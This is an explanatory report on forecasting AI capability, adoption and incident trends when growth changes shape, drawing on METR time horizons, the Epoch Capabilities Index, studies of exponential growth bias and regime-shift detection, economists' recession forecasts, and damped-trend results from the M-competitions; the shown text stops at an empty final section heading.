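# Forecasting AI capability, adoption and incidents when growth changes form

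## What does it mean for growth to change form?

A growth forecast takes past measurements of a quantity, finds a rule that describes how it has grown, and extends that rule into the future. People who follow artificial intelligence use this method to forecast what AI systems can do, how many people and firms use them, and how often they cause harm. Growth changes form when the old rule stops working. For example, a quantity that used to double every year might start adding a fixed amount each year instead, or start doubling every six months. Such changes are hard to see while they happen, because two rules can give almost the same values for the past and still differ by a factor of two within three periods.

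### The common shapes

In these formulas y is the quantity, t is time, and the other letters are constants that a forecaster estimates from data.

| Shape | Formula | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Adds b every period |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(rt) | Multiplies by e^r every period; doubles every (ln 2)/r periods |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Nearly exponential at first, then flattens towards a ceiling K |
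| Piecewise linear | y = a + bt up to date s, then y = a + bs + c(t − s) | Adds b every period before s and c after it |
| Hyperbolic | y = k / (T − t) | Faster than exponential; goes to infinity at date T |

The logistic curve is an S-curve with growth rate r(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling. While y is far below K, the growth rate is close to r and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. The growth rate falls to half of r when y reaches half of K, and it approaches zero as y nears K. The logistic is therefore a declining-rate model, meaning any model whose growth rate falls over time.

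A piecewise trend consists of straight lines joined at a breakpoint, the date at which the slope changes. Analysts often fit it to the logarithm of y, where it describes a switch from one exponential rate to another. The hyperbola is the simplest faster-than-exponential curve. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In milder faster-than-exponential curves, the growth rate keeps rising but y stays finite at every date.

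Suppose a series has the values 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years. A straight-line projection adds the latest gain, 20, every year. A constant-growth projection doubles the value every year. The logistic projection here has a ceiling of 200 and passes through the last two observations.

| Year | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling 200 | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (observed) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
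| 4 | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 112 | 160 |
| 6 | 100 | 148 | 320 |

By year 6 the highest projection is more than three times the lowest. The logistic curve gives 9.4 for the first year, against an observed 10, so the observations give almost no basis for choosing between it and plain doubling. The fitting method matters too. A least-squares line through all three observations reaches only 83 in year 6, less than the line that continues the latest gain. A hyperbola through the last two observations goes to infinity in year 4.

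### Slower growth, bigger gains

In the logistic column, the growth rate falls every year, from 100% in the last observed year to 80%, then 55%, then 32%. The absolute gains in those four years are 20, 32, 40 and 36. In the first two years after the last observed one, the absolute gain reaches a new high even though the growth rate falls.

This happens because a gain is the growth rate times the level it starts from, and the level has been rising. If a quantity grew at rate g last year, this year's gain is larger than last year's as long as this year's growth rate exceeds g/(1 + g). After a year of 100% growth, anything above 50% gives a record gain. Headlines about record growth and slowing growth can therefore both be accurate for the same year. Even in the straight-line column, the growth rate falls from 50% to 33% to 25% while the gain stays at 20.

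### Linear on which scale?

Each of the three projections is a straight line on some scale. The first is straight on an ordinary axis, and the constant-growth projection is straight on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The logistic is straight on a log-odds axis, log(y/(200 − y)). The word "linear" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is specified. This matters in AI forecasting because the two best-known measures of capability use different scales.

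The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted to express AI capability in a unit that people already understand, and they chose human working time. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, t. Then they ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

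P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constant β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives σ(0), which is one half, so h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. The S-curve in this formula describes how success varies with task length, not how capability grows over the years. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Plotted against release dates, the horizons fit an exponential very well, and Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line on the ordinary scale and a hyperbola both fit badly. The method does not force that result, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity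 of AI time horizons*.

The measure is easy to misread. A system with a two-hour horizon is usually much faster than a person on tasks it can do, so the figure is not how long it works alone. Its chance of success also varies among tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new systems, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

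The same author warns that single estimates are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In long-range forecasts, an error in the level matters less than an error in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a projection reaches a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, after 4.8 years. Halving every horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Much of the argument about AI forecasts is therefore about slopes and whether they have changed.

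A capabilities index takes another route. The usual yardstick for AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and benchmarks wear out: Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects AI data, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stitches 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who modelled the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

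score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the steepness with which scores rise. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. Because different models are tested on some of the same benchmarks, these estimates can be placed on a common scale. With α set to 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%. Four successive one-unit increases in capability raise its score to 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The first two increases each add 23 percentage points, while the last two add 15 and 7. Scores on a single benchmark can thus appear to level off while capability, as defined here, rises steadily.

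The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Percentage differences between ECI scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published index, but more than a third above it on the raw scale that Ho and colleagues used. Differences in points and changes in slope are informative, although treating equal differences as equivalent assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape.

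Now put the two measures side by side. Ho and colleagues matched capability scores to METR's horizons and found a close relation (R² of 0.85):

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Capability at the frontier, meaning among models that set a new high when they came out, had been rising in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. By the formula, adding 0.55 to C multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon was doubling about every four months. The same progress is roughly linear when measured by the ECI and exponential when measured by time horizon, so whether someone calls AI progress "only linear" or "exponential" depends mostly on which measure they use.

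### Usage, incidents and ceilings

Two further kinds of series track AI adoption and incidents. An adoption share is the fraction of a population, such as firms or adults, that uses AI by a stated definition. A user count is the number of people or accounts active in a period. An incident count is the number of harmful events recorded, usually in a database. It can rise as use grows even if each use becomes safer, so an incident rate divides the count by exposure, the amount of use in which something could have gone wrong. Reporting delays make the count for the newest period too low.

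Of these series, only the adoption share has a ceiling by definition. It cannot exceed 100%, so a constant-growth projection of it must eventually fail, though it is uncertain when. Benchmark scores have the same property. The number of individual users is limited in practice by the world's population, but the number of accounts can exceed that, and incident counts have no upper limit.

The capability measures have no upper limit either. Epoch AI notes that the ECI has no maximum, and a time horizon could in principle become infinite. Kwa and colleagues argue that if an AI system could do everything human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, its success rate would not fall below half at any task length. To reach that point, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some stage. Estimates of how much faster are close to guesswork. According to METR, changing only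 the parameter that governs this in the AI Futures group's well-known forecasting model can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

A quantity without a ceiling can still grow beyond the range a test can measure reliably. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If time horizons on its chart clustered just above 16 hours, the cause could be a shortage of long tasks.

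### Four events that share a name

Forecasters speak of "turning points" when they mean quite different things.

A series peaks when it stops rising and starts to fall. Monthly users and monthly incidents can peak, but a running total cannot, and neither can a frontier series, because it includes only new records. If AI progress stopped, the frontier of the ECI would go flat.

At an inflection point, the series keeps rising, but the absolute gain per period stops growing and begins to shrink. On a logistic curve this happens at half the ceiling, when half the growth is still to come. In the worked example, it happens between year 4 and year 5, when the curve passes 100. The same curve has no inflection point on a logarithmic axis, where it bends downwards from the start.

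A growth rate can rise or fall without a peak or an inflection in the quantity itself. For example, the growth rate has risen if a quantity used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. Ho and colleagues claim a change of this type in April 2024, the breakpoint at which their fitted slope nearly doubles. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls continuously, so no single date marks the change.

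The last kind of turning point comes from a change in measurement, which can put a bend in a chart even when the AI systems haven't changed. METR has moved to a larger set of tasks since its first paper, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical fitting error that had affected its estimates. Epoch AI refits its whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can shift without the model being retested.

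A trend can bend even when the measure stays the same, if the measure's scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with the time it takes a person. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart. AI systems improving at a steady pace would seem to speed up when they reached the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down when they passed it.

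## Do forecasters keep extending the old trend?

Forecasters sometimes keep extending the old trend until it has plainly failed, as one would expect when a change in growth is so hard to see while it happens. But psychologists who ask people to continue a series of numbers, and economists who score old forecasts against what happened, have also found that people flatten trends that are going to continue or announce breaks that haven't come. Which mistake people make depends a good deal on the kind of series and, more surprisingly, on the kind of answer they have to give.

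### People flatten exponentials

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of an exponentially growing series and asked them to predict, by intuition, a value several years later. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

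When the true series multiplied by e^b each year, people extended it as if it multiplied by α·e^(βb). Here β is the share of the growth rate that they took into account, and α is a constant that varied from person to person but was usually 1 or a little more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar put β for most people at about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

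In their example, an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. It multiplies by e each year, so it would reach 22,026 in 1980 if that growth continued. A person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 assumes it will multiply by only 1.22 a year and forecasts 403. Even a linear projection, which adds the last gain of 93 every year, reaches 613. This person is therefore forecasting a sharp slowdown rather than extending the old trend.

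Timmers and Wagenaar then tested exponential decline. They gave 35 Utrecht students half a minute for each of 21 shrinking series and told them to assume that nothing would stop the decline. One group predicted the value for 1980. The best quarter of this group answered correctly, and the median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The other group predicted when a series would fall to a certain level and did better still. Timmers and Wagenaar's explanation is that people have already seen most of the change in a shrinking series, whereas nearly all of the change in a growing series is still to come.

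The shrinking series also rule out linear extrapolation as a general explanation of the forecasts. When the same index is reversed, so that it falls from 22,026 to 403, the last yearly fall is 694. Repeating that fall would put the index below zero a year later. Linear extrapolation would therefore give too steep a decline, whereas most of the students underestimated the decline.

The wording of a growth problem makes a large difference to people's answers. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment on the spread of a disease, with more than 100 people in each group. One group read that cases were growing by 26% a day and the other that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The correct answer was about a million cases. The median guess was 15,000 in the growth-rate group and 256,000 in the doubling-time group, and 90% of the first group and 67% of the second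 gave biased answers. This is some reason to quote time-horizon trends as doubling times, as METR does. But people are worse at judging the effect of a change in the growth rate than at judging growth itself, and doubling times helped much less there. When the researchers asked how many cases would be prevented by a slowdown to 9% a day, or to a doubling every eight days, the correct answer was roughly 985,000. The median guesses were 8,600 and 82,000, and about nine in ten people gave biased answers under either wording.

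A logarithmic axis also helps. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports forecasts by 122 people during the COVID-19 epidemic. Underestimation was greatest on ordinary axes, and some of the forecasts on logarithmic axes came near the target. Longer records do not help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated straight lines precisely and with little bias.

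Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the original experiment as a case of flawed research that scientists cited more and more often once the pandemic had made its conclusion topical. But later studies with other designs also found the bias.

### Is the flattening a mistake?

A more basic concern is that these experiments count any forecast of slowing growth as an error, because the experimenter generated the series from an exponential formula. Such a forecast would often be right outside the laboratory.

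People do the same with gentler trends. Their forecasts are too low when a series rises and too high when it falls, which psychologists call trend damping. In 2013 Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested several explanations. People might start from the last point and adjust too little for the trend, or drift towards the average of the trends they had seen in the experiment. They might also have learned outside the experiment that growth tends to slow, since many real-world trends that look exponential are the early part of a logistic curve.

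Harvey and Reimers rejected too little adjustment as the explanation because people made the trend steeper when it was shallow or the curve was already levelling off. The average trend of the other series people had seen did affect their forecasts, but people who saw only one series still showed both effects. Harvey and Reimers therefore concluded that experience of real trends must also play a part. This would mean that people have an idea of how fast things usually grow and pull their forecasts towards it. Statisticians do something similar on purpose when they use a damped-trend method.

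That habit will produce good forecasts on average but poor ones when growth is unusually fast or persistent. These experiments don't show whether people notice a change when one occurs, because the underlying rule never changed.

### The regime-shift experiments

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) asked people to judge whether a computer had switched urns, in a task where everyone knew the odds. The computer began by drawing balls from a red urn, which held mostly red balls. Before each draw, it switched with probability q to a blue urn, which had the colour proportions reversed, and it never switched back. After every ball, people stated the probability that the switch had happened.

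The task has a correct answer, which comes from Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability of a switch as it stood before the latest draw, and let d be the share of red balls in the red urn divided by their share in the blue urn. After a blue ball,

odds of a switch = d × (p + q(1 − p)) / ((1 − p)(1 − q))

After a red ball, the formula divides by d instead of multiplying. The fraction allows for the chance that the switch came just before this draw, and d measures how informative one ball is. Suppose the first ball is blue. If q is 2% and the urns are 60% and 40% red, d is 1.5 and the probability of a switch rises to 3%. If q is 20% and the urns are 90% and 10% red, d is 9 and the probability rises to 69%.

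Massey and Wu suspected that people attend to the balls and neglect the system that produces them, meaning how often the urns switch (q) and how informative the balls are (d). Such people would react in much the same way under all conditions, so they would tend to react too little where the urns switch often and the balls are informative, and too much where switches are rare and the balls are noisy.

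In the first study, 40 people worked through 18 sequences of ten balls under 12 combinations of q and d. The computer showed them the values of q and d throughout and paid them for accuracy. After a blue ball in the unstable, clear setting, the median belief should have risen by 23 percentage points but rose by 12. In the stable, noisy setting, it should have risen by 6 points but rose by 2. People reacted too little in both settings, and in 11 of the 12 combinations overall. Massey and Wu predicted a larger shortfall in the unstable, clear setting than in the stable, noisy one, and in percentage points it was. As a share of the correct revision, though, the shortfall was larger in the stable, noisy setting, so these two medians alone would not be enough to show whether the prediction was right.

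Massey and Wu's second study gives cleaner evidence because they chose sequences so that quite different situations had almost the same correct answer. Three red balls followed by three blue ones, from noisy urns that seldom switch, imply a 41% chance of a switch. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies the same chance when it comes from clearer urns that switch more often. The first sequence looks like a switch, while in the second case the reason to suspect one is mostly how the urns are set up. The 32 students tended to overestimate the chance of a switch in the noisy, stable settings and to underestimate it in the clear, unstable ones. Of 27 comparisons between settings, 23 went in the predicted direction.

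In a third study, 50 students guessed the colour of the next ball. They changed their guesses 42% more often than Bayes' rule warranted, so this time they overreacted overall. They should have started guessing blue once the true probability of the blue urn passed 50%. On average, they did so at 90% in the most unstable and clear setting, but at only 11% in the most stable and noisy one.

The first and third studies used the same kind of evidence but found opposite errors. People who gave probabilities changed their estimates too little, while people who had to choose one colour or the other switched too readily. Massey and Wu suggest that people giving probabilities anchor on their previous answer and adjust it in small steps, which a yes-or-no guess doesn't allow.

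A later study, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the probability task with 30 people and fitted the same model of neglect to their answers. A reviewer objected that other models could fit as well. For example, people might pull the stated values of q and d towards the average of the values they had seen in the experiment. This is similar to one explanation Harvey and Reimers considered for trend damping. In practice, both accounts mean that people treat rare changes as more common than they are and noisy evidence as clearer than it is.

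### How economists forecast recessions

Professional forecasters know their subject and have reputations to protect, but nobody tells them q or d. The longest good record of how they deal with turning points, in the sense of a series that changes direction, comes from forecasts of economic growth. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, collected forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, both private ones averaged by the firm Consensus Economics and official ones from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. For the private forecasts the record looks like this:

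| Forecast made in | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | Recessions forecast that did not happen | Average forecast in recession years too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The IMF's forecasts were almost identical. The five recessions that forecasters predicted by April of the year before all came in or after the Great Recession, and forecasters had predicted none of the 70 earlier recessions by that point. BNN Bloomberg (2019) cites the economist Andrew Brigden's review of the IMF's record since 1988, which found that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred.

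Between April and October of the year before a recession, forecasters cut their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but by far too little. Their initial forecasts for recession years were very close to the average forecast for all years, so these economists were predicting an ordinary year more than extending a recent run of growth.

The count of 5 in 153 makes forecasters look worse than they were, because it includes only years that turned out badly. In those years, even a forecaster who had used all the available information would usually have been too optimistic. A published forecast of 1% growth is also compatible with a sizeable chance of recession. When forecasters did predict a recession in April of the year before, they were right 5 times out of 13 (38%), against a base rate of 12%, so their rare warnings carried some information.

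To test whether forecasters disliked giving bad news, An and colleagues looked at booms, which they defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasters missed those too, and in December of the boom year their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Forecasters have less reason to hide good news, so An and colleagues take this as some support for the view that forecasters lacked information. The result also fits an earlier suggestion by the economist William Nordhaus that people are too slow to adjust their forecasts after surprises, whether good or bad.

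### Revisions that predict revisions and errors

Forecasters' revisions provide a test of slow updating that doesn't single out bad years. A forecaster who has absorbed all the available news can't know which way the next revision will go. An and colleagues checked this by relating the revision between April and October of the target year to the one before it. Across all years, a one-point cut in the private forecasts was followed on average by a further cut of 0.35 points. For the IMF's forecasts, the further cut was 0.21 points.

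In recession years, this link between earlier and later revisions was no longer distinguishable from zero, and An and colleagues conclude that forecasters stop being sluggish in those years. But their regression also shows forecasters cutting their forecasts by about 1.6 points more in recession years than in other years, regardless of their earlier revisions, so they were still catching up a good deal between April and October.

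In 2015 the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced a closely related test that has become standard. It compares the revision with the error that remains:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast)

If b is zero, revisions don't predict later errors. If b is positive, forecasters revise in the right direction but too little, and if it is negative, they revise too much. Suppose forecasters raised their growth forecast from 2% to 3% on good news, and growth turned out to be 4%. The revision and the remaining error were both one point, which corresponds to a b of 1. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a b of about 1.2 for the average of US professional inflation forecasts, which is a strong under-reaction.

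The average forecast can under-react even when individual forecasters over-react. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer found this in 2020 when they ran the test on each forecaster's own errors and revisions for a range of economic and financial series. For most of the series, b was negative, which indicates over-reaction.

A small example shows how individual forecasters can move too far while their average doesn't move far enough. Everyone starts with a forecast of 2%, then receives private information that is correct on average but contains some error. Suppose these errors vary as much as the outcome does around the old forecast. Each forecaster should then move halfway towards the figure their information suggests. If everyone instead moves 70% of the way, they go too far, and b for individuals is −0.29. Averaging the forecasts, however, cancels the private errors.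 If growth is going to be 4%, the forecasters' private information averages 4%, but their average forecast moves only to 3.4%, which gives a b of 0.43 for the average.

A survey average would move too little in response to new information even if every forecaster updated perfectly, because none of them can see the others' information. A slow-moving average is therefore poor evidence that individual forecasters keep extending an old trend.

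### Flattenings that did not come

Forecasters commonly miss recessions by expecting an ordinary year when a bad one is coming. Agencies made the opposite error with solar power and birth rates, where they kept expecting a strong trend to level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay about people who assume that AI progress is due to flatten, uses the solar and birth-rate forecasts as warnings.

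In the solar case, the forecasts come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the yearly report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). According to the essay, edition after edition projected that annual solar installations would level off or dip, and each time they rose again. The IEA's projections of total capacity were therefore roughly straight lines on an ordinary scale. They resembled the answers people gave in the laboratory when asked to extend exponential growth, although the agency uses models rather than judging a chart by eye. The essay's claim that solar grew at the same rate every year is too strong. By the IEA's own count, installations hardly rose in 2018, and an observer then could reasonably have thought that they were levelling off.

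The IEA replies to such criticism that the Outlook contains scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario shows where a given set of policies would lead, and governments went on to adopt stronger policies than the scenarios assumed. This is a fair defence of a miss in any one year, but it is less convincing for a long run of misses in the same direction. If policy support and cost reductions exceed the assumptions every time, a reader who wants a forecast has good reason to adjust the next scenario upwards.

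The United Nations can less easily use this defence, because it presents its medium population projection as the middle of a range of probable paths. According to the essay, birth rates in countries where they are declining have kept falling at a constant pace, while successive UN projections showed the decline slowing. The UN had a sound reason to expect a slowdown at some point, since births cannot fall below zero, but it expected one too early. The essay accepts that reason and adds that the decline may have levelled off last year in South Korea, though not yet in Colombia or Chile.

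Linear thinking alone doesn't explain the forecasters' errors in these two cases. In the solar case, the agency projected roughly a straight line on a linear scale, which was far too low. In the fertility case, a straight line would have been more accurate than the agency's projection. In both cases, forecasters expected an unusual trend to become more ordinary sooner than it did.

The essay can't be used to estimate how often forecasts of levelling off are premature, because it is an argument and picks cases in which the predicted flattening didn't happen. It also mentions a case in which growth did level off. The airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when the last type of engine reached its limit and nobody would pay for a better one.

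### Which error is commoner?

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that people's forecasts of exponential growth are too low. The bias is stronger when people see growth rates or linear axes than when they see doubling times or logarithmic axes. For series that usually stay near an average, such as economic growth, forecasters are late to recognise large departures in either direction, and they rarely predict a large departure a year ahead that then doesn't happen.

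Recessions are fairly rare and the signs of them a year ahead are noisy, so Massey and Wu's system neglect predicts that forecasters will over-react to those signs. Published growth forecasts under-react instead. This may be partly because economists revise a number in steps. People who revised probabilities that way in the first urn experiment under-reacted in nearly every setting, including the most stable and noisy one. But the form of the answer can explain only part of the under-reaction, because people in the second experiment also gave probabilities and over-reacted in such settings. The published forecasts are also averages, which hide any over-reaction by individuals.

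People are most likely to announce a change prematurely when the data are noisy, real changes are rare and they have to answer yes or no. An analyst who must declare whether a trend has broken is in a similar position to the students who switched to blue at an 11% chance. If asked to forecast next year's value instead, the same analyst might well adjust too little.

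## How is a declining-rate model compared with a constant-growth projection?

An analyst who doubts that a trend will last can test that doubt by building a model in which growth slows and checking whether it forecasts better than a constant-growth projection. The result depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. In the best-known early test, the starting values of the calculation made more difference than whether growth slowed.

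### Setting up the comparison

The analyst first decides what the models will forecast, how far ahead and on which scale. For example, the target could be the logarithm of the longest 50% time horizon of any released system, 12 months ahead. "AI capability next year" would be too vague. The analyst also chooses between forecasting the mean and the median. A forecast made in logarithms and converted back is usually a median. If the errors in the logarithms are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is 13% higher, so two analysts with the same model could publish different numbers if one reports the mean and the other the median.

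Next, the analyst fits each model to the same data with the same loss, the formula that turns errors into a penalty. If the analyst fits a logistic curve by squared errors in raw values and an exponential by squared errors in logarithms, the two forecasts may differ because of the loss rather than the shape of the curve.

The comparison also needs simple baselines: no change, a linear trend, and a constant growth rate. For example, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* compares the historical mean and the latest observation with two smoothing methods, and separates fit to past data from accuracy on held-out data.

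 A declining-rate model that beats constant growth but loses to "no change" has not earned much trust.

The analyst then tests the models with a rolling backtest. With a 12-year record, the analyst fits every model to years 1 to 6 and forecasts years 7 to 9, then adds year 7, refits and forecasts years 8 to 10, and so on. Each refit re-estimates the growth rate, the damping and any ceiling. Gardner (2006), in a review of exponential smoothing, reports that refitting at every step was the best of three options on 261 telecommunications series. The backtest should also use the data that a forecaster had at the time, because today's version of an index that its makers keep refitting contains information from later years.

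This 12-year record gives only four forecasts at three years ahead, and neighbouring forecasts share two of their three years, so together they provide less evidence than four independent tests would. A single starting date would still be less reliable, because the ranking of methods can depend on the sample. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) found that the ranking can switch from one subsample to the next. On one large set of yearly series, dropping the last observation swapped the paper's two leading methods.

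Finally, the analyst scores both the central forecasts and the stated uncertainty. For an interval from L to U that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, a common penalty is

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, and each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score. If the outcome is 150, an interval from 100 to 140 scores 40 + 400 = 440, while one from 90 to 160 scores 70. If the outcome is 120, the narrow interval has the better (lower) score, 40 against 70. The score is proper, which means forecasters do best on average by stating the limits they actually believe. Two other proper scores use the whole distribution. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the outcome, and the continuous ranked probability score extends the absolute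 error from single numbers to distributions.

### The damped trend

The most thoroughly tested declining-rate model is the damped trend. It modifies Holt's method, which keeps a running estimate of a series' level and trend and gives recent observations more weight. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping parameter φ:

level = α × observation + (1 − α) × (old level + φ × old trend)

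trend = β × (level − old level) + (1 − β) × φ × old trend

forecast h steps ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, set how fast the estimates respond to new data. If φ is 1, the bracket equals h and the forecast is Holt's straight line. If φ is between 0 and 1, each step adds less than the one before, and the forecast approaches level + trend × φ/(1 − φ).

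Take a level of 100, a trend of 10 and a φ of 0.8:

| Steps ahead | Sum of powers of φ | Damped forecast | Undamped forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 108.0 | 110 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 114.4 | 120 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 119.5 | 130 |
| 5 | 2.69 | 126.9 | 150 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 135.7 | 200 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 140.0 | No limit |

This is strong damping. According to the textbook chapter *Trend methods*, forecasters usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98.

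A damped forecast can describe growth that continues at a constant rate until it breaks suddenly, as well as growth that fades gradually. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) derives the same forecasts from a model in which the trend continues unchanged with probability φ each period and otherwise breaks. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) explains that a trend then lasts φ/(1 − φ) further periods on average, which is four periods when φ is 0.8 and nine when it is 0.9. Suppose, for simplicity, that growth stops when the trend breaks. In the example, there is a 33% chance that the trend lasts all five periods and the series reaches 150. The forecast of 127 averages that outcome with others in which growth stopped earlier, so the most likely value, 150, is far above the forecast. A point forecast doesn't show this, which is another reason to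 score distributions.

An analyst can compare damping with constant growth by applying the same formula to logarithms, so that the growth rate shrinks instead of the yearly gain. The series 10, 20, 40 from the start of this report doubles at each step. With a φ of 0.8 it continues to 70, 109 and 155, while the logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 gave 72, 112 and 148. The two forecasts stay within 5% of each other for three years, but the damped trend eventually levels off at 640. An analyst may therefore learn very little about where growth will end from data that favour one declining-rate model over constant growth.

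### What the M-competitions found

Since the early 1980s, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run the M-competitions, which compare forecasting methods on large collections of real time series, mostly from business and economics. Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on the 1,001 series from the first competition. They held back the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, and measured errors as percentages of the actual values.

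| Steps ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, undamped | Median error, damped | Median error, undamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| Overall | 16.2% | 18.1% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Damping cut the mean error by 1.9 percentage points but the median by only 0.4, so much of its advantage came from avoiding very large misses. The error measure also favored damping, because when a quantity can't be negative, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount.

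The organisers' run of Holt's method had a mean error of 22.9%. Gardner and McKenzie got 18.1% from the same undamped method by taking its starting values from a regression line instead of from running the method backwards. That change reduced the error by 4.8 percentage points, two and a half times as much as damping did. If they had compared their damped method with the organisers' published figure, they would have credited damping with both improvements.

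The third competition, M3, had 3,003 series and used a symmetric percentage error, which divides the miss by the average of forecast and outcome. The damped trend's error was 13.6%, against 15.5% for a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. Theta was the most accurate method, at 13.0%. Gardner notes that it amounts to simple smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line through the data, so it also reduced the trend. The error measure can't explain these results, because it gives a smaller error to a forecast that is too high than to one that is too low by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%.

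*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 series. Its main score for point forecasts averages two error measures, each relative to a no-change forecast, so a score below 1 beats "no change". Holt's undamped method scored 0.971 and the damped trend 0.907. Castle and colleagues, who entered a method of their own, put "dampen trends/growth rates" first among their five principles of forecasting. Newer methods have not overturned this. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) returned to a sample of the monthly series and tested neural networks, such as Google's TimesFM-3, that had been trained in advance on large collections of data. Theta and an average of three smoothing methods, one of them damped, still beat "no change" by 7% to 9%. Four of the original M4 entries scored better than every such network, although the differences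 among those four were small enough to be due to sampling.

### Does this evidence carry over to AI?

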